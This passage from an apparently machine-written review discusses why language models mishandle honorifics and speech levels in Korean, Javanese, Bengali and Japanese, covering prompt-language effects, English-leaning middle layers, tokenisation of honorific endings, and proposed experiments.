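The second bracket is meant to measure how well the model handles each language, so subtracting it should leave the effect of language on access to local knowledge.

On general questions, every model in their main results did better in English than in each local language shown, by 0.79 on average. At that difference, a model that got half the questions right in the local language would get about 69 per cent right in English. Results on local questions were mixed, and the local language was ahead mainly for Chinese and French. After the subtraction, the local language had an advantage in 98 per cent of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have the local knowledge, but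 that their weaker command of the language hides it.

The translations could produce at least part of this result. The general questions were translated from an English test, while the local questions were written in the local language and translated into English by Claude Sonnet 4. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it favours English on the general questions and the local language on the local ones, and the subtraction adds these two effects together. Native speakers checked the translations of the local questions, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

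Even so, the conclusion fits the Persian and Japanese studies in which prompts in the local language made models more polite. The four closed models, which had some of the smallest English advantages, also answered most local questions better in the local language without any correction. For a recent large model, a prompt in Korean may therefore be reasonable. The study used only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show which prompt language would produce better verb endings.

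### English inside the model, and split endings

Researchers have also looked for causes inside the models. A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can convert each layer's activity into the word it most resembles. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) and *LinguaMap* (2026) summarise work in which the middle layers lean towards English words even when the input and output are in another language. English has one word for "you", so a model that planned its Bengali sentences in English might lose the difference between *āpni*, *tumi* and *tui*.

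English seems to have this role because of its share of the training text. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) puts that share at 89 per cent for Llama 2. It also cites findings that Swallow, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Japanese, and LLM-jp, a model built for Japanese, default to Japanese instead. A model's default language can affect what it recalls. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that telling models to think in a language that didn't suit the task often made them worse at retrieving facts.

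None of this work tested honorifics, and the idea that English-like layers lose politeness is a guess. A layer's activity is a long list of numbers, and the nearest English word captures only part of it. In Braun's Japanese model, a classifier identified the honorific scenario most accurately at layer 15 of 28, in the middle of the model. Braun's items have flaws, but the result gives no sign that the distinction disappears there.

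Another possible cause is the way models split text into tokens. Tokenisers usually merge characters that often occur together, and the resulting tokens may not match units of grammar. For example, the Korean word *hasimnida* ("does", formal and honouring the subject) is written in the syllable blocks *ha-sim-ni-da*. The block *sim* contains both the honorific *-si-* and the start of the formal ending, so a tokeniser that keeps blocks whole can't put the two markers of respect in separate tokens.

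Several proposals would make tokens follow grammar more closely. *VerChol* (2026) would split Korean verbs into roots and endings. The Tamil tokeniser in *Morphology Aware Reversible Semantic Tokenization and Hierarchical Word Composition* (2026) has a separate token for the respectful "you". *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) raises the same concern about Polish endings. These papers offer designs and arguments, but no published test appears to measure whether splitting an honorific ending makes a model misuse it.

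The cases give little reason to expect tokenisation to have a large effect. Javanese often marks respect with different words, such as *dhahar* for *mangan*, which should be easier for a tokeniser to handle than Korean, but the Javanese results were at least as bad as the Korean ones.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The 160 Javanese scenarios would be a good starting point. Researchers could give the same model four prompts, each adding something to the one before:

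1. A description of the two people and the situation
2. The name of the speech level that each person should use
3. A list of common words at that level
4. A finished line at that level from a different conversation

A large improvement at the second prompt would mean that the model had trouble choosing a level. An improvement at the third would suggest that it lacked the words. If it improved only at the fourth, crowding out would be more likely, since the model already had the words but needed a stronger prompt to use them.

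For models whose probabilities are accessible, researchers could also measure an instruction's strength directly by recording the odds of two forms in many sentences, before and after adding the instruction. If the reweighting explanation is right, the instruction should multiply the odds by a similar factor whether the form starts out common or rare. Sijan and colleagues have already extracted such probabilities for Bengali pronouns from six models.

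Longer texts would show whether errors accumulate. In letters with 30 verbs, independent errors would be spread evenly, while gradual drift would make them more frequent near the end. A model that had chosen the wrong speech level would make errors from the first verb onwards. The same letters could test general instruction following if the prompt, in English or the local language, also limited the number of paragraphs. A model that kept to the limit but not to the speech level would have a problem specific to honorifics.

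Researchers would have to train models from scratch to distinguish missing forms from crowding out for certain. Chen and Jumelet recommend training on different mixtures of data, partly because the developers of the models they tested haven't released the training text. For Javanese, researchers could train several small models on the same million words of Krama and add one, ten or fifty million words of Ngoko. If the models wrote worse Krama as the amount of Ngoko grew, the cause would be crowding out, because every model would have seen the same Krama text.
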